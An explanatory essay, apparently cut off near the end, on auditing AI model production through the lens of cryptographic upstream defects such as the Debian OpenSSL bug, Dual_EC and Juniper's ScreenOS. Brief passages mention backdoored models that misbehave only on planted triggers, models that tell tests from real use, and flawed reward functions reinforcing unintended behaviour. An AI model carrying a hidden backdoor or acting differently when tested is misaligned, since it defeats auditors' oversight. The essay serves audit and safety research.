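# Auditing how AI models were produced when flaws cannot be seen in the outputs

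## What inspecting a finished product can and cannot show

An audit of an AI model is an independent examination of whether the model does what its developer claims and whether people can safely rely on it. Auditors usually work on the finished model, either by asking it questions and judging the answers or by reading the numbers that make it up. Both methods miss some defects, because these enter while the developer is making the model and leave nothing in it that an inspector would recognise. A flaw that enters during production, by mistake or on purpose, is an *upstream defect*. The finished product available for inspection, whether a model, a program file or a cryptographic key, is the *artifact*.

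Cryptographers encountered upstream defects well before AI developers did, and three cases are especially well documented. From 2006 to 2008, the operating system Debian shipped a faulty version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption package, whose random numbers an outsider could predict (Weimer, 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*). Dual_EC, a random number generator approved by the US standards agency NIST, depends on published constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015, *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*). Certified security chips generated keys with a hidden regularity that let Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017, *ROCA*) compute the keys' secret half.

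### Keys and the random numbers behind them

A cryptographic key pair consists of a public key, which the owner hands to everyone, and a private key, which the owner keeps. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key decrypts it. RSA is one of the most common systems of this kind, and Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, give its arithmetic. A program picks two large prime numbers p and q at random, multiplies them to get N, and publishes N together with a second number e. The private key is

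d = e⁻¹ mod (p − 1)(q − 1),

which means that e times d leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

In a small example, p = 3 and q = 11, so N is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, then d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and transmits the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets the message back as the remainder, 4. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and so work out d, but by 2012 nobody had publicly factored a well-made N of 1,024 bits, which is about 300 digits long.

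This protects the owner only if p and q are unpredictable. An attacker who can guess how the program picked them doesn't need to factor anything. Most software draws its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which NIST (2000) defines as using a known algorithm to produce a sequence of bits from an initial value, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same sequence and, other things being equal, the same key. Software whose generator can start from only a few thousand seeds can therefore produce only a few thousand keys, however many digits each one has, and an attacker can compute them all.

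The owner of such a key will notice nothing, because the equation for d holds however p and q were generated. A weak key therefore encrypts, decrypts and signs exactly as a strong one does. Heninger's team found hundreds of thousands of machines securing connections with keys generated from too little randomness, according to its project page, *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*.

Testing a random number generator's output is of limited help. NIST publishes a set of 15 statistical tests for randomness, but the same document warns that no set of tests can certify a generator for a given use (NIST, 2010). In *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, Saarinen argues that NIST should withdraw the document, mainly because standard cryptographic algorithms pass the tests even when they run without a secret seed, which makes their output completely predictable. He wants evaluators to review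 the generator's design and measure the physical noise that feeds it. They must measure the noise before any processing, because processing makes poor noise look as random as good noise.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour comes from its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network. OPEN-1B, a small model from the company Gensyn, has 1.61 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Developers set weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training in order.

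Developers first collect text from across the internet, filter out harmful material and remove duplicates. In *pretraining*, the model predicts what comes next in this text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical material or well-written answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a *reward function* scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from human judgments or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers have also used this stage to train models to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer. Because training favours whatever scores well, a mistake in the reward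 function changes the weights in ways that reinforce behaviour the developer never meant to reward.

A model's final weights depend partly on chance. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single training seed determines which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. Two runs that draw different random numbers diverge immediately. Even with the same seed and data, different chips add long sums in different orders and round differently, so someone who faithfully repeats a published recipe on different chips ends up with slightly different weights. An auditor therefore cannot treat a small mismatch as evidence of cheating or rule out cheating because the weights nearly match.

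A model's *training pipeline* consists of the data, code, settings, random numbers, reward signals and hardware used to make it, along with the order of the steps. The product is a file of weights, which contains no list of what went into it. Donaghy and colleagues classify models by how much outsiders can access. They distinguish closed models, which people can only query through the company's service; open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download; and open-source models, whose data and recipe are also public. They add a "fully auditable" tier for their own model, where an outsider can rerun any training step and compare the result exactly. The most capable models are at the closed end of this range, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the public knows little about how their developers make them.

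### Auditing the artifact and auditing the process

An *artifact audit* examines the finished product, while a *process audit* examines how its maker produced it, using the data, code, logs, machines and people involved. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies auditors' access similarly. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only query the model. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect its weights and inner workings. *Outside-the-box* access covers documentation, training data, code and the developer's internal findings, which a process audit uses.

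There is a good case for starting with the finished model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends that every audit include at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whereas documents about a training run might describe a different model or an earlier version. Querying is also easy to repeat and works whatever the model's internal design. But the paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since they match only on the inputs the auditor tried. A sample of questions will almost certainly miss a *backdoor*, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs known to whoever planted it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so even answers to ordinary questions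 are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in practice.

Even if an audit of a finished model finds no flaws, it does not establish how the model was produced. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, reviews methods that examine the returned model using benchmark scores, marks embedded in the training data, or tests for memorised examples. None of these methods establishes by itself that the provider followed the declared process. A model can achieve the scores the customer expected even if the provider also trained it on undisclosed data.

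Process audits are limited because the evidence usually comes from the party being audited. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that testing models in isolation cannot settle every claim about safety, and that auditors need secure access to training processes, records of computing use, governance documents and staff. They propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out any material deception by the company at the highest. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a process audit today still requires considerable trust in the developer.

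Engineers hope to replace some of that trust with *attestation*, a signed statement that others can check about how something was made or what a machine ran. It adds to an artifact's *provenance*, the record of its origin and production. *Process-level attestation* covers the steps of production as well as the identity of the finished file. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of what such a statement can cover. A certificate can establish that a stated program, run on a stated input, gave a stated output. It can also establish that the program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate. Similarly, proof that a training run used a certain dataset does not establish the quality of that dataset.

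### Three grades of invisibility

"Undetectable" covers several quite different situations, and it helps to sort them by what an inspector would need in order to see the defect.

A defect is **visible in one artifact** if anyone who knows the pattern can find it there. ROCA keys now fit this definition. Nemec and colleagues released tools that examine a single public key, and they believe the tools give practically no false alarms and miss practically nothing. Chips with security certificates had carried the flaw since at least 2012, but inspectors did not know the pattern until the researchers found it by studying the statistics of a large number of keys exported from smartcards.

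A defect is **visible only by comparison** if each artifact looks sound alone and the fault appears only when many are compared. For example, the toy key 33 and a second key, 51, have a greatest common divisor of 3, and this shared prime lets anyone factor both. For real keys, finding the common divisor takes microseconds, although factoring either key alone would be infeasible. Heninger and colleagues ran this calculation across some 11 million distinct values of N and recovered the private keys of 64,000 web servers and similar machines, 0.5% of those they had scanned. They suspected that they had missed other weak keys. A key that depends only on a device's configuration and the moment it was switched on may be guessable even if it shares no prime with any other key. Comparison also requires a large population, which an auditor doesn't have at a laboratory that trains one large model at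 a time.

The hardest grade of defect is **invisible without a secret**, meaning that no feasible test reveals it to anyone who lacks a particular piece of information. Dual_EC is the standard example. Its possible secret is a *trapdoor*, a number that makes an otherwise infeasible computation easy for its holder. To recover that number, an outsider would have to solve an instance of the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, as Schneier and colleagues point out, and nobody knows a practical way to do so with ordinary computers at the sizes in use. A test does exist in principle, so the invisibility depends on an assumption about how hard the computation is, which a better algorithm could overturn. The design can still raise suspicion. According to Saarinen, a trapdoor function is often a warning sign where simpler cryptography would do. Reviewers can see that somebody could hold a secret,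 but they can't tell from the constants whether anybody does.

Defects can move between grades as people learn more about them. When the Debian flaw came to light, a US government alert, *TA08 137A*, described the result as certain keys being far more common than they should be, which one sees by comparing keys. Debian promised a detector for known weak keys, which made it possible to identify one from that key alone. A trapdoor does not become easier to detect merely because people know where to look.

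### Honest mistakes and planted defects

None of these grades depends on anyone's intentions, and the same flaw can be introduced by accident or on purpose. In *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*, Schneier (2008) observed that flaws in random number generators are very easy to create by accident and very hard to discover afterwards. He added that reducing a generator's randomness was the US National Security Agency's favourite technique when it routinely weakened commercial cryptography.

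The Debian flaw looks like a mistake, and Schneier and colleagues treat it as one, but they also use it to illustrate *plausible deniability*. Even if someone had planned the change, it could still have been believably explained as the work of an honest engineer without cryptographic training. A better clue to intent is what they call control, meaning how far the person who introduced a weakness can limit who exploits it. Anyone could exploit Debian's weak keys, whereas only the holder of the secret number could exploit Dual_EC. A weakness that serves a single party suggests design, although inspecting the constants cannot prove that their author kept the number, and a saboteur willing to let others exploit a flaw could choose one open to everyone.

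Any evidence about intent is in the production history: who made a change, what they wrote about it at the time, and who chose a constant and how. An honest maker's records may be enough for an auditor to find a mistake, but if the maker is dishonest, the auditor needs records that the maker cannot alter without being detected.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Cryptographic tools help with that. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same string. A *digital signature* is a value that the owner of a private key computes from a file. Anyone can check it with the public key, and a valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved that exact file.

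In Debian's 2008 notice, Weimer listed the size and hash of every repaired package and signed the whole message, so that users could check that what they downloaded was what Debian had released. (The notice used the hash function MD5, which cryptographers have since broken; SHA-256 is a common replacement.) Debian could have issued the same kind of notice with the faulty package two years earlier, and every hash and signature would have matched, because they establish only which file this is and who vouches for it. Signatures also depend on good random numbers, so Weimer advised users to treat every key of one type, DSA, as compromised if they had ever used it for signing on an affected Debian system, even if they had generated it elsewhere.

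A *commitment* uses a hash to fix data at a point in time. A developer who publishes a dataset's hash before training begins can keep the data private, but cannot substitute other data later without causing a hash mismatch. Donaghy and colleagues use a single hash to commit to the entire OPEN-1B training run. Because a developer can also commit to a false record of training, auditors must *replay* the record to check whether it is true, running a recorded step again to see whether it gives the recorded result.

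## The Debian OpenSSL bug, 2006 to 2008

In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors in running programs, was producing warnings about OpenSSL (Edge 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). The warnings were about *uninitialised memory*, which is memory that a program reads before writing anything there. Such reads are usually mistakes, and the many harmless warnings from OpenSSL made it hard to spot real ones in the programs that used it. When Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package for Debian, changed the code to silence the warnings, he removed nearly everything unpredictable from OpenSSL's random numbers on Debian and on systems derived from it, such as Ubuntu. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2008-0166.

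### Two identical lines

OpenSSL's generator keeps a *pool*, which is the running state of a hash function. Programs feed unpredictable data into the pool, mainly from the operating system's own source of randomness, and the generator hashes the pool to produce random numbers. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) stresses that hashing can only concentrate the unpredictability fed into it, not create more.

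The function RAND_add mixed a block of data into the pool. A second function, RAND_bytes, produced the random numbers and wrote them into memory supplied by the calling program. Before overwriting that memory, RAND_bytes mixed the old contents into the pool too, on the theory that they might be slightly unpredictable and could do no harm. Those contents were often uninitialised, which explains most of the warnings. Both functions mixed in data with the same line of code, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`.

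The line was not needed in RAND_bytes, and OpenSSL's developers had already given users of Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind, a way to switch it off. In RAND_add, however, the line put seed data into the pool. Valgrind sometimes flagged it there too, because a few callers passed RAND_add a buffer they had only partly filled, and Roeckx disabled the line in both functions.

From then on, RAND_add discarded whatever it received. It still raised OpenSSL's estimate of how much randomness the pool held, so the safeguard that makes RAND_bytes return an error when the estimate is too low did not catch the problem. Almost the only input that still varied was the process ID, the number an operating system assigns to each running program. RAND_bytes mixes in this ID so that two copies of a program don't generate the same numbers.

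At the time, process IDs on Linux ran from 1 to 32,767, so a given program on a given type of processor could make only 32,767 different keys of any one type and size. The affected processors fall into three groups that lay out numbers differently in memory, so Debian's wiki lists a total of 98,301 possible streams of random numbers.

### How the change passed review

On 1 May 2006, before making the change, Roeckx wrote to an OpenSSL mailing list. He quoted the two lines, admitted he had no idea how removing them would affect the generator, and asked for opinions. Cox reprints the two substantive replies, neither of which pointed out that one of the lines fed the seed into the generator. One reply, from an address at openssl.org, favoured removing the lines if that helped with debugging. The other writer had compiled OpenSSL with its Purify setting, found that the warnings disappeared, and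 agreed that leaving out the uninitialised memory was useful.

Whether this amounted to approval is disputed. A reader told Cox that "if it helps with debugging" is not permission to ship the change to everyone, and Cox conceded that he hadn't noticed that reading. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) reports that Ben Laurie of OpenSSL's core team blamed distributors who alter security software. Edge thinks OpenSSL deserved some of the blame, because its developers deliberately used uninitialised memory without documenting it.

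Cox calls it a failure of process rather than intelligence. Roeckx's message gave the two lines without naming the functions that contained them, and Cox believes that an OpenSSL developer who compared the file before and after the change would probably have caught the error. That may be optimistic. Tim Hudson, who had once handled vulnerability responses for the security company RSA's developer software, writes in *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008) that he missed the context when he first read the patch, even though he already knew from Debian's announcement that something was badly wrong. He needed the whole file to see that the two identical lines had different purposes.

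### Sound keys and suspicious collections

Each key worked normally, and the random bytes behind it showed no pattern because they came from a good hash function. Cox told a reader who had suggested better tests that the generator would have passed any randomness test he could imagine that ran within a single process. According to Debian's change log, from 15 May 2006 the package would not build if OpenSSL's own regression tests failed, and the faulty version built without trouble.

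The keys looked wrong only in a collection. Suppose that n people each make a key of the same type and size, with the same program on the same type of processor, and that every process ID is equally likely. The second key differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/32,767, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/32,767, and so on. Multiplying these together gives, to a close approximation,

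P(no two keys alike) ≈ e^(−n(n − 1) / (2 × 32,767)).

With 214 keys there are 214 × 213 / 2 = 22,791 pairs, so the exponent is about −0.696 and the probability that no two keys match is almost exactly one half. Twenty keys would contain a match less than 1% of the time, and a thousand would almost certainly contain one. Some process IDs are more likely than others, which makes matches more common. Nobody should ever see a match among properly generated keys.

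The process ID still varied OpenSSL's output enough to hide the loss of the other randomness. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) notes that Debian assigned process IDs in sequence, so a tester who ran the key program 214 times in a row on one machine would have got 214 different keys. Repeats appeared between machines, or on one machine after a restart. Cox points out that if OpenSSL had not mixed in the process ID, its output would have been completely predictable, and someone would probably have noticed long before the package reached a stable release.

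One administrator did notice the repeated keys while managing virtual servers for a marketing company (Finnie, 2024, *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug*). A few months after Debian 4.0 came out in April 2007, he saw that more than half of his new servers had the same SSH host key, which identifies a server to people logging in remotely. Smaller groups of servers shared other keys. The problem disappeared when he tried to reproduce it. His servers all started from the same minimal system and ran the same setup script, so the key program usually received the same process ID, but the extra commands he typed while investigating changed that ID. He gave up, replaced the duplicate keys and didn't report them. He understood what he had seen only when Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008.

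Weimer's announcement credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. How he made it is known only second-hand, from a commenter on Cox's post who quoted a chat with Bello. In the chat, Bello called the discovery an accident and said he had needed a lot of prime numbers and had been getting repeats, though not every time.

### Checking a single key

Once the cause was public, anyone could run the faulty generator with every process ID, save the resulting public keys, and look up a suspect key in the list. Attackers could save the matching private keys as well. Generating the keys took hours to days, according to Yilek and colleagues. Debian released a detector with about 256,000 hashes of weak keys, and its updated SSH software rejected listed keys where it could.

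The early lists were incomplete because the same process ID led to different keys depending on the key's type and length, the processor, and the program that asked for it. On Debian's wiki, volunteers describe making keys with a version they knew to be faulty and finding that the detector flagged none of them. One concluded that the detector's list covered only 2,048-bit keys from a different program. Yilek's team used a modified copy of OpenSSL to build a fuller list, with 294,912 keys for each key length. It covered 32,768 process IDs, three types of processor and three variants of how OpenSSL treated a particular file in the user's home directory, but the team warned that it might still have missed some variations. A match also revealed the process ID and type of processor behind the key, information about its origin that a properly made key doesn't contain.

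Weak keys had also reached machines that never ran the faulty software. If a user generated a key pair on Debian and installed the public key on another system to log in there, an attacker could get into that system by trying each key on the list. Edge reports that the Debian project suspended key-based logins on its own machines. It also reset all passwords, since someone might have recorded login sessions and could now decrypt them.

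### Slow repair

Debian's update fixed the generator but left existing keys weak, so each owner had to replace them. Yilek and colleagues measured how quickly that happened. They took 59,100 addresses of secure web servers that people on the University of California, San Diego network had contacted over 56 days. Starting on 17 May 2008, four days after the announcement, they connected to every address about once a day for 173 days and compared the keys with their list.

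Of the 51,838 servers that answered at least once, 751 presented weak keys. By the end of the study, 507 of these had switched to sound keys, 206 had not, and 38 had stopped responding. Many of the servers shared a certificate, the signed document that ties a public key to a website's name. When the team counted servers with the same certificate as one, about half of the resulting 473 cases were still weak on the last day. The sample favours sites popular on one American campus, so the share of weak servers may have differed elsewhere.

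In earlier studies of serious software flaws, administrators typically fixed half of the affected machines within 10 to 20 days and did little after that. After the Debian bug, they were still replacing keys five months later. Yilek's team suspects that much of this was routine, with owners making new keys on updated machines as old certificates expired. But in 34 cases a server got a new certificate and still had a weak key. In 16 of these, the same certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' keys, had approved the same weak key again.

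Some of the keys were still in use sixteen years later. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) examined DKIM, a system in which mail servers sign outgoing email so that recipients can check which domain it came from. Of 355,055 RSA keys published for domains on a list of the million most popular websites, 855 (0.24%) were Debian weak keys. They included only 22 distinct keys, and 777 were copies of a single key, most of them traceable to one email company. Anyone could have forged signed email from the affected domains, which included cisco.com, oracle.com and 1password.com.

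Böck guesses that companies set up DKIM in 2007, when its specification appeared, and never changed the keys. The specification doesn't require key changes, and DKIM has no equivalent of the rules that require web certificate authorities to reject known bad keys. A reliable test for a single key had existed for most of that time, but nobody responsible for these keys had run it.

### What an auditor could have read

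Few products have a more open production history than Debian. In the change log for 4 May 2006, Roeckx wrote that OpenSSL would no longer add uninitialised data to the random number generator, gave the Valgrind warnings as his reason, and cited the bug report. The mailing-list exchange and the source code were also public. In the code, the crucial line was disabled under a comment repeating his explanation, as a reader showed in the discussion below *Cryptographic weakness on Debian systems* (2008), a notice on the Linux news site LWN. Roeckx concealed nothing, but his description was wrong because the line added all data to the generator's pool, initialised or not.

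The log was also misleading about timing. On 17 September 2006 Roeckx recorded that he had moved the modified file "to the right place, really fixing" the reported bug, and Weimer's announcement identifies that day's upload as the first vulnerable version. So for four months the log seems to have listed a change that the distributed package did not contain. An auditor might have caught the mismatch, but if Debian had then corrected the package, it would have become vulnerable sooner.

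Rebuilding the package would not have exposed the error either. Reproducible builds let outsiders compile published source code and check that the result is identical to the program the maker distributes. The mistake was in the source code, so the rebuilt package would have contained it too, and the check would have passed.

To find the flaw, an auditor had to ask what still fed the pool after the line was removed. Cox notes that the user who filed the original bug report had already proposed a correct fix, and the Purify setting mentioned on the mailing list disabled only the dispensable line. Nobody connected these facts for 20 months. When LWN reported the news on 13 May 2008, one of the first readers to comment accepted the explanation in the code and doubted that the problem was serious. About two hours later, another reader worked out that the disabled line had probably supplied nearly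 all the generator's randomness. He was reading code that had been public throughout, but he already knew it contained a fault.

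## Dual_EC and constants of unknown origin, 2004 to 2015

Cryptographers had already described a kind of flaw that, unlike Debian's, only its author can exploit. In *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*, Young and Yung (1996) examined how the maker of a sealed encryption device, such as the US government's Capstone chip, could attack its users. They showed that the maker could use a secret number to recover a user's private key from output that looks normal to the user and to any outside tester. Someone who takes the device apart still can't recover the key this way, because the secret number isn't inside. They called the study of such attacks *kleptography*.

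NIST standardised Dual_EC ten years later. It could work in much the same way, but its design was public, so nobody had to open a sealed device to study it.

### Two points and the number that links them

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic uses remainders on division by a large prime. Two points can be added to get a third, and multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding s copies of P together. Computing sP is quick even when s is enormous, but finding s from P and sP, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible on the curves in use.

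Dual_EC fixes two points, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s as its state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe each step. Writing x(·) for the first coordinate of a point, the generator computes

output = x(sQ), next state = x(sP).

Now suppose that someone knows the number d for which P = dQ. From an output they can reconstruct the point sQ, and multiplying it by d gives

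d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so they can compute every later output as well.

For example, suppose the generator uses the very small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and P = 3Q = (10, 6), so that d is 3. If the state is 2, the generator computes 2Q = (6, 3) and outputs 6. It also computes 2P = (16, 13), so its next state is 16. An eavesdropper who sees the 6 can find the two points on the curve whose first coordinate is 6, which are (6, 3) and (6, 14). Multiplying either point by 3 gives a point whose first coordinate is 16. The eavesdropper now knows the state and can predict that the next output will be 10, the first coordinate of 16Q.

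In the real standard, the numbers are 256 bits long and the generator drops the top 16 bits of each output, which is only a small obstacle for an eavesdropper. *The basic back door*, a page on a website that documents the case, explains that the eavesdropper tries up to 65,536 values for the missing bits and checks each one against the next stretch of output.

Some of a program's random numbers are secret keys, but others travel over the network in the open, and the eavesdropper can start from those. Bernstein and two colleagues, with a larger group, tested how well this attack worked against TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They replaced P and Q in several commercial libraries with points whose d they knew. A cluster of 16 processors then recovered the state in about two seconds for one library from RSA Security and in about an hour for another.

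### Why nobody can tell from P and Q

On these curves, some number d links any P to any Q, so the existence of d is not evidence of anything. The concern is whether anyone knows d. Q's maker could multiply P by a secret random number, which makes d easy for the maker to compute, or pick a point at random in a way that leaves no one knowing d. Both methods can produce any point on the curve with practically equal likelihood, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power, who could calculate d from P and Q, could not tell whether Q's maker had known it.

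Neither the generator's outputs nor its published algorithm can reveal whether anyone knows the trapdoor d, because the generator never uses d. For the same P, Q and seed, it produces the same stream of numbers whether or not anyone knows d.

If Q's author had obtained it by hashing a published phrase, anyone could repeat the calculation, and the author would have had to solve the discrete logarithm problem like everyone else to find d. An author who started from a secret number and then destroyed it has no comparable way to prove the destruction. Schneier pointed out in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* in November 2007 that neither NIST nor anyone else could show that nobody had the secret.

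### The bias was another flaw

Dual_EC also has an ordinary statistical defect. About 65,536 different first coordinates lead to each 240-bit output, and roughly half of them belong to points on the curve. If each candidate has an even chance of being on the curve, the number on the curve averages 32,768, with a standard deviation of 128, so outputs commonly differ in likelihood by about 0.4%. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, reported a bias to NIST in March 2006 and called its practical impact modest. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko published a stronger attack in May.

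Anyone with the curve's equation and enough output can detect the bias, but detecting it reveals nothing about d. Someone who knows d could predict the generator's output even if it were perfectly uniform. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, write that the bias made the trapdoor easier to use, which seems to confuse the bias with its cause. Prediction is easy because the generator drops so few bits, which also causes the bias. Bernstein and colleagues point out that outputting far fewer bits per step would have dealt with both problems. NIST could therefore have closed the trapdoor in 2006 even if it had only been trying to fix the bias, but it published the standard that June without reducing the bias.

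### From a draft standard to a default setting

NIST took much of the text for its standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), where the National Security Agency (NSA) had first proposed Dual_EC. Kostyuk and Landau think this route mattered because it kept the algorithm away from the academics who usually look for flaws in NIST's proposals. ANSI charges so much for membership that few universities belong, and only national bodies can join the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). By contrast, NIST had chosen its encryption standard AES a few years earlier through an open competition, in which researchers published attacks on the candidates and a design by two Belgians won.

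By the summer of 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved ISO's own draft standard for random number generators, which did not include Dual_EC. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's work. The replacement included Dual_EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO's 2005 standard also included the algorithm.

Don Johnson of Entrust presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop in July 2004. On 27 October, John Kelsey, one of two NIST employees writing the coming standard, emailed him to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key." Anyone who has that private key can easily compute the trapdoor d, which is its inverse. Johnson added that a public procedure could produce Q instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss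 it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why it was significant. He had left a note beside a passage on Dual_EC's security in an internal draft, admitting that he had reached the limit of his competence and asking for help from Johnson or "one of the NSA guys."

On 21 January 2005 the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application that described the trapdoor, how "trusted law enforcement agents" might use it, and how to prevent its use by deriving Q from the hash of an arbitrary string. *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* reports that the US patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense that spring, and that in February 2006 an NSA reviewer recommended against keeping it secret. The application became public on 27 July 2006, about a month after NIST issued its standard, Special Publication 800-90,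 with Dual_EC as one of four approved generators.

Daniel Brown, one of the two inventors, later wrote that he had tried to make the possibility known "at first quietly," through the patent and a remark in a paper. The patent application attracted almost no attention until December 2013.

According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft had also raised the problem with ANSI in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to pass certification. It added that other users could reasonably generate their own points. NIST added an appendix explaining how to do so verifiably, but the text advised against it, and products that used other points could not be certified under the rules. Kelsey said that as far as he knew, nobody had used this option.

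Kostyuk and Landau fault NIST for responding to the warning by asking whether anyone had corrupted the algorithm, when it should have asked whether anyone could have. The published mathematics was enough to answer that question. NIST found no evidence of corruption, but it had no access to the NSA's records of how the agency chose Q.

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow described the trapdoor in a short talk at Crypto, a cryptography conference. They did not accuse anyone of holding the secret numbers. That November Schneier urged people not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm in the standard.

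Dozens of commercial libraries offered Dual_EC, and RSA Security's BSAFE used it by default. Most cryptographers had assumed that Dual_EC was finished, partly because it was about a thousand times slower than the other generators.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The *Times* said that agency memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. Within five days NIST reopened the standard for comment and advised against using Dual_EC, although the mathematics had not changed since 2007. According to the overview page *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST proposed a revision without the algorithm on 21 April 2014 and published the final version on 24 June 2015, nearly eight years after the Microsoft talk.

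### What is known about the NSA's intentions

The NSA supplied Dual_EC's two points. Johnson wrote at the time that the agency had stopped him from discussing a safer way to make Q. Its budget papers listed efforts to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies." Reuters reported in December 2013 that the agency had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE.

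The claim that the NSA kept d and used it is an inference. Nobody has published the number or shown a message that the NSA decrypted with it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the NSA wanted a certified generator for its own equipment, and he had expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. He also said he had told NIST to let others use whatever parameters they liked.

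The slowness had puzzled Schneier too in 2007, when he couldn't see why anyone would willingly adopt such a trapdoor. His account would explain why the NSA wanted its own points in the standard. But it does not explain why Johnson had to keep quiet about a public procedure for Q, or why an agency that expected no outside users would pay a company to make the algorithm its customers' default. Bernstein and colleagues also count a technical change against the NSA. In the 2006 version, programs that mixed fresh data into the generator at each request often blocked prediction by accident. A revision in March 2007 added an extra update of the state, which made prediction possible again for anyone who could guess the fresh data. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but the three cryptographers describe a simpler change that would have done this better.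 A clumsy committee might have made the same choice, so the revision is weak evidence by itself. The emails, the memos and the payment make a strong case that the NSA intended to have a trapdoor. All of that evidence came from leaks, journalism and freedom-of-information requests, years after the standard was published.

### Juniper's replaced constant

Juniper Networks sold firewalls that protected private connections between offices and ran an operating system called ScreenOS. In October 2008 its engineers added Dual_EC to ScreenOS, using their own Q rather than NIST's. In August and September 2012 the company shipped releases in which somebody had replaced that Q. Juniper discovered this only in 2015, during an internal code review, and announced on 17 December that unauthorised code could let an attacker decrypt customers' connections.

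Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues examined dozens of ScreenOS releases for *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. Juniper had said in 2013 that its design was safe even if Dual_EC was not, because it only used Dual_EC's output to feed a second generator. The researchers found that the second generator never ran. Its loop shared a counter with the Dual_EC routine, and the counter had already passed its limit when the loop began. Callers therefore received raw Dual_EC output. The 2008 release that introduced this flaw also lengthened a random value that ScreenOS sends unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, enough to reconstruct Dual_EC's internal state. Each change could have been an innocent engineering decision, and the researchers could not tell from the software why Juniper had made them.

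To confirm the weakness, researchers bought a Juniper device, replaced its Dual_EC constant Q with one for which they knew the secret value d, and decrypted the device's connections using only recorded traffic. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS, the device's operating system, had not noticed that the second random number generator was idle.

The 2012 intruder changed only one coordinate of Q and the answer that the device's self-test expected. Nobody without the relevant d could tell the output of either the old or the new ScreenOS from random numbers, so no measurement of a running device could have revealed the swap. Debian's administrators could at least notice repeated keys. Checking the software's signature would not have helped either, because these were Juniper's official releases. Comparing one release with the next would have shown that a constant had changed, and the company's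 source code history might show when and through whose account.

A customer who made that comparison still could not have known which Q to trust. Juniper has never explained how it generated the original Q, so it is unknown whether anyone held the trapdoor before 2012. Juniper's first repair restored that Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

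### Constants from a public recipe

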